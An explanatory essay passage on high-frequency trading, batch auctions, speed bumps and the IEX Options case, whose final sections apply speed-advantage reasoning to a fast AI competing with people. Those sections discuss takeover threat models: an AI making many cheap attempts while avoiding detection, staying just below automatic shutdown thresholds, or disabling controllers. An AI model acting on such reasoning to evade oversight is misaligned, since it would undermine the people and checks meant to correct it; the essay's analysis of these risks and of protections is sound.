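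The pause also covered only the future. Shares kept trading in New York, and many fell furthest after the future had begun to recover. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at least 60% away from the securities' prices minutes earlier. Regulators responded with automatic pauses for individual shares. On 24 August 2015, these stopped trading nearly 1,300 times, mostly in funds that hold baskets of shares. The pauses were meant to bring traders back, but some probably kept them away, because a market maker can't easily price or hedge a fund when some of the shares it holds are paused.

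When the Chicago pause ended, the exchange in effect held one batch auction by matching the accumulated orders at a single opening price.

### How a frequent batch auction works

Budish and his co-authors want exchanges to hold such auctions all day, many times a second. Budish (2016), in *A Market Design Perspective on the HFT Debate*, gives the rules:

1. The exchange collects orders for a fixed interval, such as 100 milliseconds. Traders may change or withdraw their orders during this time, and nobody else can see them.
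2. When the interval ends, the exchange adds up how many shares buyers want and sellers offer at each price. If no buyer will pay what any seller asks, nothing trades and the orders wait for the next auction.
3. If supply and demand meet, every trade takes place at the one price where they balance. Among orders at the same price, those left over from earlier auctions go first. Orders that arrived during the same interval share what is available in proportion to their size.
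4. The exchange publishes the result and the remaining orders, and the next interval begins.

*On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) describes an auction in which buyers want 20 shares at 10.00 Taiwan dollars and 50 at 9.99, while sellers offer 50 at 10.00 and 50 at 10.01. Twenty shares trade at 10.00, and 30 stay on offer at that price. If Alice had posted 30 of the 50 shares offered at 10.00 and Bob had posted the other 20, both during this interval, Alice would sell 12 and Bob would sell 8, even if Alice's message arrived 90 milliseconds before his.

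Most of the time, these auctions would differ little from today's markets. In most 100-millisecond intervals, nobody trades a typical security. If only one investor wants a few shares, she would buy them at the ask, much as she does now. The auctions would differ when public news arrives and many computers respond.

In the jump of August 2011, Alice was offering 500 shares of the fund at $112.42 when news from Chicago made each share worth about $112.665. In a batch auction, she has until the end of the interval to cancel. If she misses the deadline and five snipers each want all 500 shares, a sniper who bids $112.42 will lose to one who bids $112.43, who will lose to one who bids $112.44, and so on up to $112.66, the highest price that still leaves a profit. At $112.66 the snipers want 2,500 shares and Alice offers 500, so the auction price is $112.66 and each sniper gets 100 shares. Alice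 receives $112.66 per share although she asked for only $112.42. She loses $2.50, compared with $122.50 when Carol's message arrived first.

But batch auctions protect Alice only if the snipers compete with each other. If Carol alone had the news, she could bid $112.42 and keep almost the whole gain. Batch auctions therefore don't protect market makers from an insider, or from a firm so much faster than its rivals that none of them can reach the same auction.

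### When a head start still matters

Write τ for the length of the interval and δ for one trader's lead over another. The lead matters only when news arrives so late that the faster trader can still get an order in and the slower one can't. That period lasts δ in each interval. If news arrives at random moments and δ is shorter than τ, the chance that the lead matters is

δ ÷ τ.

With a lead of 100 microseconds and an interval of 100 milliseconds, it is 1 in 1,000. The table compares different leads and intervals.

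| Lead over the slower trader | Auction every 10 milliseconds | Every 100 milliseconds | Every 5 seconds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 microseconds | 1% | 0.1% | 0.002% |
| 1.5 milliseconds (one-way saving on the 2010 cable) | 15% | 1.5% | 0.03% |
| 250 milliseconds (a person's reaction time) | 100% | 100% | 5% |

In the sniping model, the firms raced for a prize of 3 a minute. With auctions every 100 milliseconds, a firm 100 microseconds ahead of everyone else could gain only about 0.003 a minute from its lead, so speed that costs 0.5 a minute would no longer be worth buying.

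As the bottom row shows, the proposed auctions every 100 milliseconds would remove the advantage one computer has from being slightly faster than another, but a person watching a screen would still miss two or three auctions before she could respond to news. If the news made her posted quote stale, competition among the computers would at least get her close to the right price for it, though she still couldn't profit from the news herself.

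Aquilina and colleagues estimate that trading in London would be 17% cheaper without latency arbitrage, which gives an idea of what batch auctions could save. The figure is roughly what races cost other traders divided by the average spread, so it depends on market makers passing on the whole saving and their other costs staying the same.

### Objections to batching

Nobody knows the best interval between auctions. Budish suggests 10 or 100 milliseconds, which is long for a computer but too short for people to notice. The shorter the interval, the more a small speed advantage is worth. With a longer interval, investors wait longer, on average half the interval, and the price may move while they wait. For the share in the earlier random-walk example, the typical move is about 0.25 basis points in 100 milliseconds and 1.8 in 5 seconds. The price is as likely to move in an investor's favour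 as against her, so she bears more risk but shouldn't lose on average. A market maker has a bigger problem, because she can't sell what she has just bought until the next auction.

Traders might also wait until the last moment to send their orders. If they could see each other's orders, everyone would want to go last, so Budish would keep orders hidden during the interval. But outside news would still give traders a reason to wait. A firm that can safely send its order 50 microseconds before the close can use news that arrives too late for a firm that must send it 2 milliseconds before. This is the same lead of δ, so it rarely matters when the interval is long, but exchanges would have to handle a burst of messages before every auction.

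Competition from other exchanges is harder to deal with, because an American investor who doesn't want to wait can go to an exchange that trades continuously. A new type of market also needs market makers and investors to join at about the same time, since neither group will use it without the other. According to Budish, American rules also implicitly assume continuous trading. When Indriawan and colleagues wrote in 2021, Cboe was the only American exchange company with approval for batch auctions. It planned to hold them on one of its smaller exchanges and keep a continuous order book running alongside them.

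### Taiwan goes the other way

The Taiwan Stock Exchange used batch auctions and then gave them up. It had matched orders every five seconds since 2014, and according to the Taipei Times (2020) it was the only major market to do so throughout the day. After about ten years of preparation, it switched to continuous trading on 23 March 2020, expecting trading to become more efficient. The switch came at an unlucky time, just after the pandemic had cut the value of Taiwanese shares by $340 billion in two weeks.

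Indriawan and colleagues compared the 100 largest Taiwanese companies with similar companies in South Korea, which had a comparable early experience of the pandemic and kept its trading rules. In their main test, they compared the three months before February 2020 with the three months after April 2020.

| Average cost in Taiwan, in basis points | Batch auctions | Continuous trading | Change relative to Korea |
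|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Adverse selection | 4.66 | 8.43 | +36.4% |
| Market makers' other costs and profit | 17.73 | 15.07 | −10.9% |
| Spread that traders paid | 22.38 | 23.50 | +5.1% |

Adverse selection rose by 36.4%, as the sniping model predicts, so about 27% of the adverse selection under continuous trading came with the new system. Indriawan and colleagues attribute a similar share of all adverse selection in London, 33%, to latency arbitrage. The increase was also largest in the most heavily traded shares, where races should be most common.

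The effect on the total cost of trading is less certain. The components sum to the total in the raw averages, but not quite in the estimates relative to Korea. A rise of 36.4% on 4.66 is 1.7 basis points, and a fall of 10.9% on 17.73 is 1.9, which together would make trading slightly cheaper, but the separate estimate for the spread is a rise of 1.1 basis points. In less heavily traded shares, the two effects cancelled out. Continuous trading may have reduced market makers' other costs by letting them adjust their holdings at any time instead of every five seconds, or it may have increased competition among them.

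Taiwan's tax on share sales is a reason to doubt that sniping caused all of the increase in adverse selection. Sellers pay 30 basis points, or 15 if they are market makers. A sniper who buys shares at a stale quote and resells them must gain at least that much to break even, and most price changes are far smaller. Traders who wanted to buy or sell anyway could still pick off stale quotes without paying extra tax, so some of the increase may come from them.

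Citadel Securities, one of the world's largest high-frequency traders and market makers, reached the opposite conclusion about the spread. Its *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) compares Taiwan with Hong Kong and reports lower spreads, more liquidity and steadier prices after the change. The firm has an obvious interest in continuous trading. Neither comparison market is ideal, because Hong Kong was in political turmoil in 2019 and 2020 and Korea banned short selling in March 2020. The Korean comparison is somewhat more convincing because it matches individual companies by size, trading volume and volatility, and because its result holds when the researchers change the months they include.

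Trading volume rose in both studies. Indriawan and colleagues think latency arbitrage probably drove the increase, since every snipe is a trade. Some of their measures of how efficiently prices reflected information improved, and others got worse.

Taiwan's experience supports the claim that batching protects market makers, but it gives less support to the 17% saving. The 5.1% difference in Taiwan is closer to the 2.6% fall in the spread that Indriawan and colleagues report when rain interrupted microwave links in the United States. Neither event was a test of exactly what Budish proposes, because rain slowed only some strategies and Taiwan's auctions lasted 5 seconds rather than 100 milliseconds.

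### Delaying orders

A speed bump is a less drastic change, because the exchange still processes messages one at a time and only delays some or all of them. Delaying every message equally does not by itself change who wins a race. If Carol's order and Alice's cancellation both arrive 350 microseconds later, Carol's order still arrives first.

IEX, an American exchange that opened to share trading in 2016, delays every incoming order by 350 microseconds by sending it through a 38-mile coil of optical fibre. Meanwhile, its software monitors prices on other exchanges and can cancel or reprice a quote that is about to become stale, on the market maker's behalf. Rosenbaum (2026) describes the system in *Citadel Securities LLC v. U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission*, a federal appeals court ruling.

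Suppose a price changes at another exchange in New Jersey, and messages from there take 200 microseconds to reach IEX. Carol's computer responds within 10 microseconds, so her order enters the coil at 210 microseconds and comes out at 560. IEX's software receives the news at 200, which gives it 360 microseconds to move Alice's quote. If Alice's computer took 20 microseconds to respond with its own cancellation, the cancellation would come out of the coil at 570, after Carol's order. Alice doesn't have to be faster than Carol, because IEX moves the quote for her with a head start that no firm can buy.

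In 2016, Budish objected that IEX's system protected only hidden orders whose prices followed those on other exchanges. The SEC let IEX extend this protection to publicly displayed quotes in 2020. But IEX's software still relies on signals from other exchanges to detect that a price is changing. If every exchange waited for the others' signals, there would be fewer to act on.

Some exchanges have delayed only orders that would trade immediately, and not market makers' quotes and cancellations. TSX Alpha in Canada introduced such a delay, of 1 to 3 milliseconds, in 2015. A market maker who is slower than the snipers can then always cancel in time, as long as the difference in speed is smaller than the delay. She can also avoid trading with ordinary investors. When a pension fund sends pieces of a large order to several exchanges, she sees the first pieces trade elsewhere and withdraws her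 quote before the delayed piece arrives.

Researchers disagree about how this affected the wider Canadian market. *The Value of a Millisecond*, by Chen, Foley and colleagues, found that market makers on Alpha gained while costs across the market rose. A Bank of Canada paper, *Speed Segmentation on Exchanges*, found no evidence of a change in overall trading costs.

Random delays weaken small leads without choosing a favourite. Suppose the exchange holds each message for a random time between zero and D. A message with a lead of δ then beats one rival message with probability

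½ + δ ÷ D − ½(δ ÷ D)².

If the exchange delays each order by a random time of up to 10 milliseconds, a trader with a 100-microsecond lead wins 51% of the time instead of always. But when five snipers race one market maker to her stale quote, one of them still gets it at the old price about five times in six. The snipers can also improve their odds by sending copies of their orders, as traders on Arbitrum did. If each sends ten and the market maker sends a single cancellation, her chance of escaping falls from 1 in 6 to 1 in 51.

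Other proposals could make matters worse. Budish points out that requiring quotes to stay in the book for a minimum time would stop Alice from cancelling a stale one. He also argues that a tax on trading would have to be large to affect the race, and that investors would end up paying it.

### The fight over IEX Options

IEX's newest exchange applies its system to options, where stale quotes are a bigger problem. American exchanges list about 1.5 million options on some 11,000 shares and other equity securities. When one share price changes, a market maker may have to update hundreds or thousands of quotes. Market makers provide more than 99% of the quotes, so if they withdraw, investors have few others to trade with. According to IEX, spreads on options nearly doubled over the past decade and the number of market makers fell.

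The SEC approved the exchange on 18 September 2025. Citadel Securities, which handles about 30% of American trading in options on shares, asked the court to overturn the approval. Citadel denied that latency arbitrage was a real problem in options and that IEX's software could target it accurately. Its lawyer argued that the rule "discriminated in favor of one sophisticated set of market participants", according to Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Challenge to IEX Options Venue Draws 11th Cir. Scrutiny* (2026).

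The lawyer had a point, because the direct beneficiaries are professional market makers. Bloomberg's *Citadel Securities Loses Court Fight Over New IEX Options Venue* (2026) reports that the court cited letters from some of Citadel's smaller rivals, who said latency arbitrage was harming the market. Ordinary investors gain only if market makers pass on their savings, and they lose if the software withdraws a quote they were about to accept.

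The court rejected the challenge on 29 May 2026. The decision shows that the SEC may approve such a system, but it isn't independent evidence that the system works. The judges deferred to the SEC on whether there was a problem and whether IEX's solution would be effective, according to Notice & Comment's *Eleventh Circuit Review—Reviewed*.

IEX Options opened on 2 October 2026, according to the clearing house OCC (2026). In *Trading Hours and Holidays*, IEX gives a tentative timetable for adding securities in six stages until 30 October, and expects market makers to use the repricing tool for only some options. It is too early to measure the effect on spreads, but IEX's share exchange offers some guide to demand. After ten years it has about 8.5% of trading on American exchanges, or just over 4% of all American share trading, so its protection has attracted steady business but has not drawn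 most traders away from faster markets.

### Who has to agree

Citadel Securities fought IEX's rules in two federal courts and lost both times. Being much faster than the SEC did not help it. Every order on an exchange has to pass through the exchange's computers, so a firm that wants to trade there must accept the delay. Exchanges have less power to set such rules when the same shares trade elsewhere. Taiwan's exchange could change the rules for nearly all trading in its shares at once, whereas an American exchange that batches orders has to persuade traders to come. Only a regulator could make every American exchange batch orders. In 2014 the SEC's chair said she was wary of rules that tried to set the best trading speed, though she was open to exchanges trying batch auctions themselves.

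Slow institutions also need enough time to act. IEX waited more than a year after winning approval to open its options exchange. Investors could wait because each race costs them very little and winning thousands of races doesn't give a firm control of the SEC. A crash leaves no time for hearings. On 6 May 2010, a computer at the Chicago exchange stopped trading using a trigger people had chosen in advance, so nobody had to notice the danger and decide what to do. Knight Capital had no such control, and its staff made the problem worse during the 45 minutes they had to respond.

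Even an exchange that has the power and time to change its rules may prefer to keep the speed race going. Budish notes that BATS, then a large American exchange company, earned over 60% of its 2011 revenue from services such as colocation and fast data. Exchanges also charge by volume, and Taiwan's exchange gained volume by abandoning batch auctions. IEX could choose differently partly because it was new and had no large business selling speed. For the established exchanges, which handle most of the trading, to change their rules, they would have to give up that income voluntarily or a regulator would have to force them.

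## What does this imply for a fast AI competing against slower humans?

Fast traders win on exchanges whose rules favour speed. The argument's fourth step extends that result to the rest of the world, where a fast AI would supposedly beat slower humans even if neither could predict events. Several writers on AI have argued nearly the opposite, that extra intelligence is of little use in an unpredictable world.

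### Why unpredictability might limit an AI

In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Kaj Sotala quotes and argues against a passage on the limits to prediction by Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher. In a 2016 discussion of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Lawrence wrote that uncertainty builds up as a forecaster looks further ahead, until more computing power stops helping. Good decisions depend on predictions, so he concluded that a limit on prediction also limits how intelligent any decision can be.

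Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, base a similar argument on chaos theory. A system is chaotic if small uncertainties about its present state grow exponentially. Suppose the uncertainty starts at ε and doubles every day. After t days it is ε × 2ᵗ, and a forecast becomes useless once this reaches R, the whole range of plausible outcomes. That takes

log₂(R ÷ ε) days.

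Measuring the present twice as precisely therefore adds one day of useful forecasts. A thousandfold improvement adds ten days, and a millionfold improvement twenty. Nobody can reduce ε to zero, because quantum physics guarantees some uncertainty at the scale of atoms. Weather simulations, Heninger and Johnson's main example, are less accurate after about ten days than a guess based on the local climate.

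Pinball is even harder to predict. Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculates that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk. An initial error the size of an atom becomes as large as the disks after 12 bounces. A player who measured the ball's position a thousand times as precisely could predict only about four more bounces.

Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, accept that AI may far outperform people in many fields but argue that its advantage shrinks as plans get longer. A chess program can sacrifice its queen for a gain many moves later because the rules are fixed and it can work through the possible replies. A company faces so many unpredictable people that a plan with thousands of branches is of little use. They therefore expect an AI engineer to be much more valuable than an AI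 chief executive.

Barak and Edelman also think most discussions compare the wrong rivals. People competing against an AI with long-term plans would have their own AI for short-term work, such as writing a program or designing a bridge, which someone can judge on its merits right away. They imagine two firms, one run by a person with AI engineers and advisers and the other run entirely by AI, and doubt that the AI-run firm would have a large advantage.

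As evidence, Barak and Edelman cite the cognitive tests that Swedish men took on entering the army. The heads of companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the average, compared with 1.2 for doctors. They reason that if running a large company depended mainly on processing information quickly, its leaders would come from the top 0.1%. But boards also choose leaders for their experience and contacts, and differences among people may be weak evidence about a machine far outside the human range.

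Sotala cites figures that seem to suggest the opposite. Among people selected in youth for ability found in about one person in 10,000, 19% later earned patents, compared with 1% of the general population. The two findings are compatible because inventing something is the kind of work that Barak and Edelman call short-term.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they think forecasts of events such as elections contain a large "irreducible error", and that skilled people are already close to that limit. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially those working in teams, at forecasting or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They consider speed irrelevant in most areas. Where a task does need superhuman reactions, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build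 a narrow automated tool and people keep control of the rest.

### How close are people to the limit?

The prediction about forecasting is easier to test than the others. Sotala describes a tournament run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, in which volunteers estimated the probability of political events. Forecasters received a Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is

2 × (p − o)²,

where p is the probability given to "yes" and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and always answering 50% scores 0.5. In the first year the best volunteers, known as superforecasters, scored 0.25 and the others 0.37. The superforecasters were also more accurate 300 days ahead than the others were 100 days ahead.

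Most people were therefore well short of the limit, though this can't show how close the best ones were. In 2026 an AI system won a Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament on the website Metaculus. That counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction but doesn't refute it, because a system can win a tournament by a small margin and with some luck, and their prediction compared AI with trained teams.

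The result is less of a problem for Barak and Edelman, who expect AI to do well over short periods. According to Sotala, people can predict political events reasonably well up to about a year ahead, but their accuracy falls towards chance after three to five years. Winning a tournament over a much shorter period doesn't show that an AI could do better than people at predicting events three to five years ahead. But if AI does become the better forecaster, the argument from high-frequency trading becomes somewhat less relevant, because the AI would have better foresight as well as greater speed.

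### Who actually mentions trading?

These writers mostly use trading to make other points. Barak and Edelman count both carrying out trades and choosing shares to hold for the next week as short-term tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor mention high-frequency trading as a risk that regulators responded to after the 2010 flash crash. Sotala lists the future prices of individual shares among the things that experts can hardly predict. Heninger and Johnson don't discuss trading.

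Barak and Edelman could accept everything that trading records show, because people still own and direct the fast firms. When such a firm beats a human market maker, people with short-term AI have beaten a person without it. High-frequency trading therefore supports the claim that speed wins contests more than the claim that an AI would win them for itself.

### The reply from relative advantage

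Gwern's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* argues that a small advantage over competitors can be enough to win. He was answering an objection about computing rather than unpredictability, that many problems need so much more computing as they grow that a powerful AI could solve only slightly larger ones than people can. Gwern replies that a limit shared by both sides means only that neither is all-powerful. A horse can win a race by a fraction of a second, and an investor who earns an extra 1% a year can become far richer than the rest. He suggests that slightly faster reactions might be enough for self-driving cars to replace human drivers.

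His reply doesn't carry over completely to chaos. Someone who can't solve a large problem exactly can often find a good approximation or buy more computers. Neither helps much with a chaotic forecast once the uncertainty covers the whole range of possible outcomes. If both sides can only guess, neither has even a relative advantage.

*Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* also objects that the argument from chaos proves too much. Applied to humans, the same argument seems to show that people can't carry out plans in a chaotic world, yet they do. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks chaos makes planning hopeless, but a weaker one to Barak and Edelman, who claim only that the advantage of being cleverer shrinks.

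People succeed partly because they don't need to predict everything they deal with. A LessWrong reader replying to *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* pointed out that people cope with weather by preparing for whatever comes. Heninger notes that professional pinball players avoid the parts of the machine where the ball moves chaotically and score mostly where they can predict its path. A reader replying to *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball* concludes that their potential scores are almost unlimited.

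Control of this kind depends on noticing and correcting errors, so reacting quickly is an advantage. Sotala accepts that an AI couldn't draw up one perfect plan for taking over the world, but he thinks it could still adapt to new situations faster than its human opponents, much as a strong games player beats a novice without planning every move in advance.

### What a delay costs

Suppose two sides measure a chaotic situation equally well, but one always acts on older information. If the error doubles every day, a side whose information is one day old faces twice the initial error, and one whose information is five days old faces 32 times (2⁵) as much.

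The table starts with an error of 0.1% of the full range of outcomes. With that starting error, forecasts fail after about ten days, as they do for the weather, though the daily doubling of the error is only an illustration.

| When the outcome occurs | Error with current information | One day behind | Five days behind |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Today | 0.1% | 0.2% | 3.2% |
| In 2 days | 0.4% | 0.8% | 13% |
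| In 4 days | 1.6% | 3.2% | 51% |
| In 6 days | 6.4% | 13% | Useless |
| In 9 days | 51% | Useless | Useless |
| In 90 days | Useless | Useless | Useless |

Neither side can predict 90 days ahead, but the faster side knows much more about this week. Because errors double each day, a side that is five days behind would have to measure 32 times as precisely to catch up. This doubling is why better measurement helps so little, and why each day saved is worth as much as halving the initial error.

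The advantage also lasts longer than in the random-walk example, where a small delay made almost no difference to a forecast for next month. Here, the slower side's error remains 2 or 32 times as large as the faster side's until the slower side's forecasts fail altogether.

But being faster is valuable only if the situation changes during the delay. If uncertainty doubles every D days, a delay of L days multiplies the error by

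2^(L ÷ D).

The next table shows how much this adds to the slower side's error.

| Uncertainty doubles every | One minute behind | One hour behind | One day behind |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Minute | 100% | Overwhelming | Overwhelming |
| Day | 0.05% | 3% | 100% |
| Year | 0.0001% | 0.008% | 0.2% |

An AI that answers in a second instead of an hour has a decisive advantage in the first row, a small one in the second and almost none in the third. Negotiating a long deal or building a factory would usually be closer to the bottom of the table, while breaking into a computer network might be near the top.

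The calculation also assumes that the slower side has to work out its response after the event. People can prepare one in advance, as the Chicago exchange did with its automatic pause, and have a computer carry it out immediately, but only for events that someone has thought of.

### One attempt or millions

Even where speed gives an AI an edge, the edge may be too small to rely on in a single attempt. Virtu's tiny edge produced steady profits only because the firm used it millions of times.

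Gwern uses chess to show how repetition helps the stronger player. From the players' ratings, he estimates that a leading program of 2016 would win about 94% of its games against Magnus Carlsen, possibly the strongest human player in history. He puts its chance of winning a five-game match at 99.8%, because it can lose a game and still win the match. But if a plan has 20 steps, each with a 94% chance of success, and one failure ruins it, the chance that the plan works is 0.94²⁰, or about 29%.

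An AI might avoid this problem by making many cheap attempts instead of one grand one. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure has a probability d of alerting people, who then stop any further attempts. If the AI keeps trying until one of these things happens, it eventually succeeds with probability

p ÷ [p + (1 − p) × d].

For attempts that each have a 1% chance of success, the results are:

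| Chance that a failure stops further attempts | Chance of eventual success |
|---:|---:|
| 0% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 91% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 100% | 1% |

High-frequency traders are in the top row because an exchange doesn't expel a trader for losing a race. An AI trying to take something that people want to keep would be further down. How far down depends on whether people notice failed attempts and can act on them. When each attempt is unlikely to succeed, doubling the chance of catching a failure protects people about as well as halving the chance that an attempt works.

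### Does the first to act win?

An exchange gives the whole prize to the trader whose message it processes first, but most contests have no such rule. A court doesn't decide for whichever side files its papers first, and a hospital can wait for several bids before it buys a scanner. In those cases, an AI that finishes a millisecond or even a day early gains nothing unless its work is better.

Gwern answers that some ordinary markets also turn a slight lead into a large one. For example, if people join a network because their friends already use it, an early lead can be hard to overcome. But in such a market a lead may have to be months long to matter, and the company also has to attract people who decide at human speed.

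Computer security is much closer to an exchange. Once someone publishes a flaw in a widely used program, every computer that still has the flaw resembles a stale quote, because attackers try to exploit it before the owner installs a fix. Barak and Edelman expect AI to become better than people at hacking. They also think people could use AI to write far more software that is mathematically proven secure, which would leave attackers with fewer flaws to exploit.

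Such proofs would help, but a fast attacker could still look for a weakness they don't cover. Gwern describes how the US National Security Agency got around good encryption by intercepting computers in the post and tapping private cables.

### Learning without quick results

A trader knows within about ten seconds whether a snipe has paid off. Someone who changes a company's strategy may wait years to find out whether it worked, and by then many other things will have changed.

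This matters for reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and learns from the rewards that follow. Barak and Edelman point out that useful feedback can become exponentially rarer as tasks get longer. If every step has a probability q of leading to a dead end, the chance of completing H steps and getting a reward is

(1 − q)ᴴ.

If q, the chance of failure at each step, is 5%, the program completes 10 steps about 60% of the time but 100 steps only about 0.6% of the time. Barak and Edelman described this obstacle when GPT-3 was a prominent example of what AI could do, and it shrinks as programs become more reliable. The chance of completing 100 steps rises to 37% with q at 1% and to 90% with q at 0.1%.

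The outside world also limits how quickly a program can practise. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, partly because mistakes on real roads are dangerous. Companies had to make the cars safer before driving them in more places and collecting better data.

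Sotala replies that an AI can learn a lot from records. Chess players study old games by guessing a grandmaster's next move and checking it, and an AI could do the same with recorded conversations. It could also learn mathematics and programming with little outside contact. His reply is convincing for skills with many recorded examples, but less so for an AI taking over a modern government, since no records of such attempts exist.

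### When winnings make the next win easier

A fast trading firm can't take over the market by reinvesting its profits, because more money doesn't create more stale quotes to trade against. An AI's gains might not have this limit. Gwern argues that small advantages can accumulate into crushing ones, as compound interest does. An extra 1% a year multiplies a fortune by about 2.7 over a century.

He also notes that software is easy to copy. Running another copy of a Go program takes only another computer, whereas a human Go champion is selected from millions of children and trained for at least 15 years. But more copies don't necessarily make more total profit. If Virtu ran a thousand copies of its trading program, they would still have to split the profit from the same investors and price jumps.

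An AI's gains would compound only if it used them to make the next gain larger. The most obvious way to do this is to improve its own software, which Sotala thinks an AI might do if it became good at programming and mathematics. Barak and Edelman reply that an AI's performance may depend mostly on data and computing power. If so, rewriting its own code would bring diminishing returns, and the AI would have to get more hardware, which takes longer.

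AI may be more worrying than high-frequency trading, because nobody has shown that an AI's gains would always be limited.

### Opponents who can stop the contest

On an exchange, slower people can pause trading or delay orders. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend similar protections for AI, including shutting a system down automatically when it crosses a set threshold and giving each program access only to what it needs for its task. They don't want a person to approve every action, because approval would either become a formality or leave a careful firm unable to compete with a less careful one.

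These protections work best when every action passes through one place, as orders do on an exchange. No single computer handles everything an AI might do on the internet, and an AI that knew a threshold might stay just below it.

Unpredictability can help people regain control from an AI. In the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, one reader argued that steering a chaotic system requires constant correction. If people cut off the AI's access to the system, its influence would fade. The same reader pointed out that a simple controller can undo a cleverer opponent's interference if it reacts more quickly. Speed matters more than intelligence in that case, but people can also gain speed by automating their controls.

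The reader added an important exception for an opponent that can disable the controllers. Cutting off access also can't undo permanent damage, such as a death in a hospital, whereas a stock exchange can cancel some bad trades after a crash.

### When people have to check the work

Where people still have to approve the work, a faster AI saves less time than its speed suggests. Suppose one person takes 50 minutes to do a job and another takes 10 minutes to check it. If an AI does the first part in one minute, the job takes 11 minutes instead of 60. Even an infinitely fast AI would only reduce that to 10, so the job can never get more than six times as fast.

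There is a similar gap in software development. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (reported by MIT Sloan, September 2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%. Downloads didn't rise to match. He et al. (July 2026) point to human review as the bottleneck.

The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of how much the other work matters. If coding became 2.8 times as fast while everything else took as long as before, a 30% rise in releases would mean that coding had originally made up about 36% of the work. Even instant coding would then raise releases by only about 56%. The real proportion may be quite different, because the 180% increase in coding used here is the highest estimate and writing more code isn't the same as finishing it sooner.

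These delays are partly a choice, since a firm could release software without checking it, and an AI acting against people's wishes wouldn't wait for their approval. Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to discourage this, because badly controlled AI makes too many expensive mistakes. Knight Capital's losses suggest they are right about the expense, though the risk of such losses didn't lead Knight to install adequate controls. The download figure suggests a limit that is harder to remove, since an AI can't make people want more software just by producing it faster.

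### Would rivalry among fast AIs protect people?

If several AIs were equally fast, they might compete away one another's profits. That wouldn't necessarily help anyone slower, just as competition among fast firms doesn't reduce a slow market maker's losses in the sniping model.

Competition helps people when it forces the fast side to offer them better terms, as it does with snipers in a batch auction. Companies that sell AI services might compete on price in the same way. But if several AIs were racing to exploit the same flaw in a hospital's computers, more competitors would only mean that the flaw was exploited sooner.

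Evidence from trading on news is somewhat more encouraging. Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, asked a language model whether headlines were good or bad news for a company. Its answers helped predict the share's return the next day, but the profits from trading on them declined as more people adopted such models. An investor who happens to buy a few hours after the news probably benefits from this competition because the price has already adjusted, but a market maker whose old quote is still standing when the news arrives does not.

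People could also use one AI to guard against others, as Barak and Edelman suggest. But a guard that only matches the others' speed may not be enough, because a market maker racing several equally fast snipers usually loses. The guard may need a head start like the one IEX gives its own software.

Nor would rivalry necessarily last. The two main bidders in Arbitrum's auctions stopped competing seriously after ten months.
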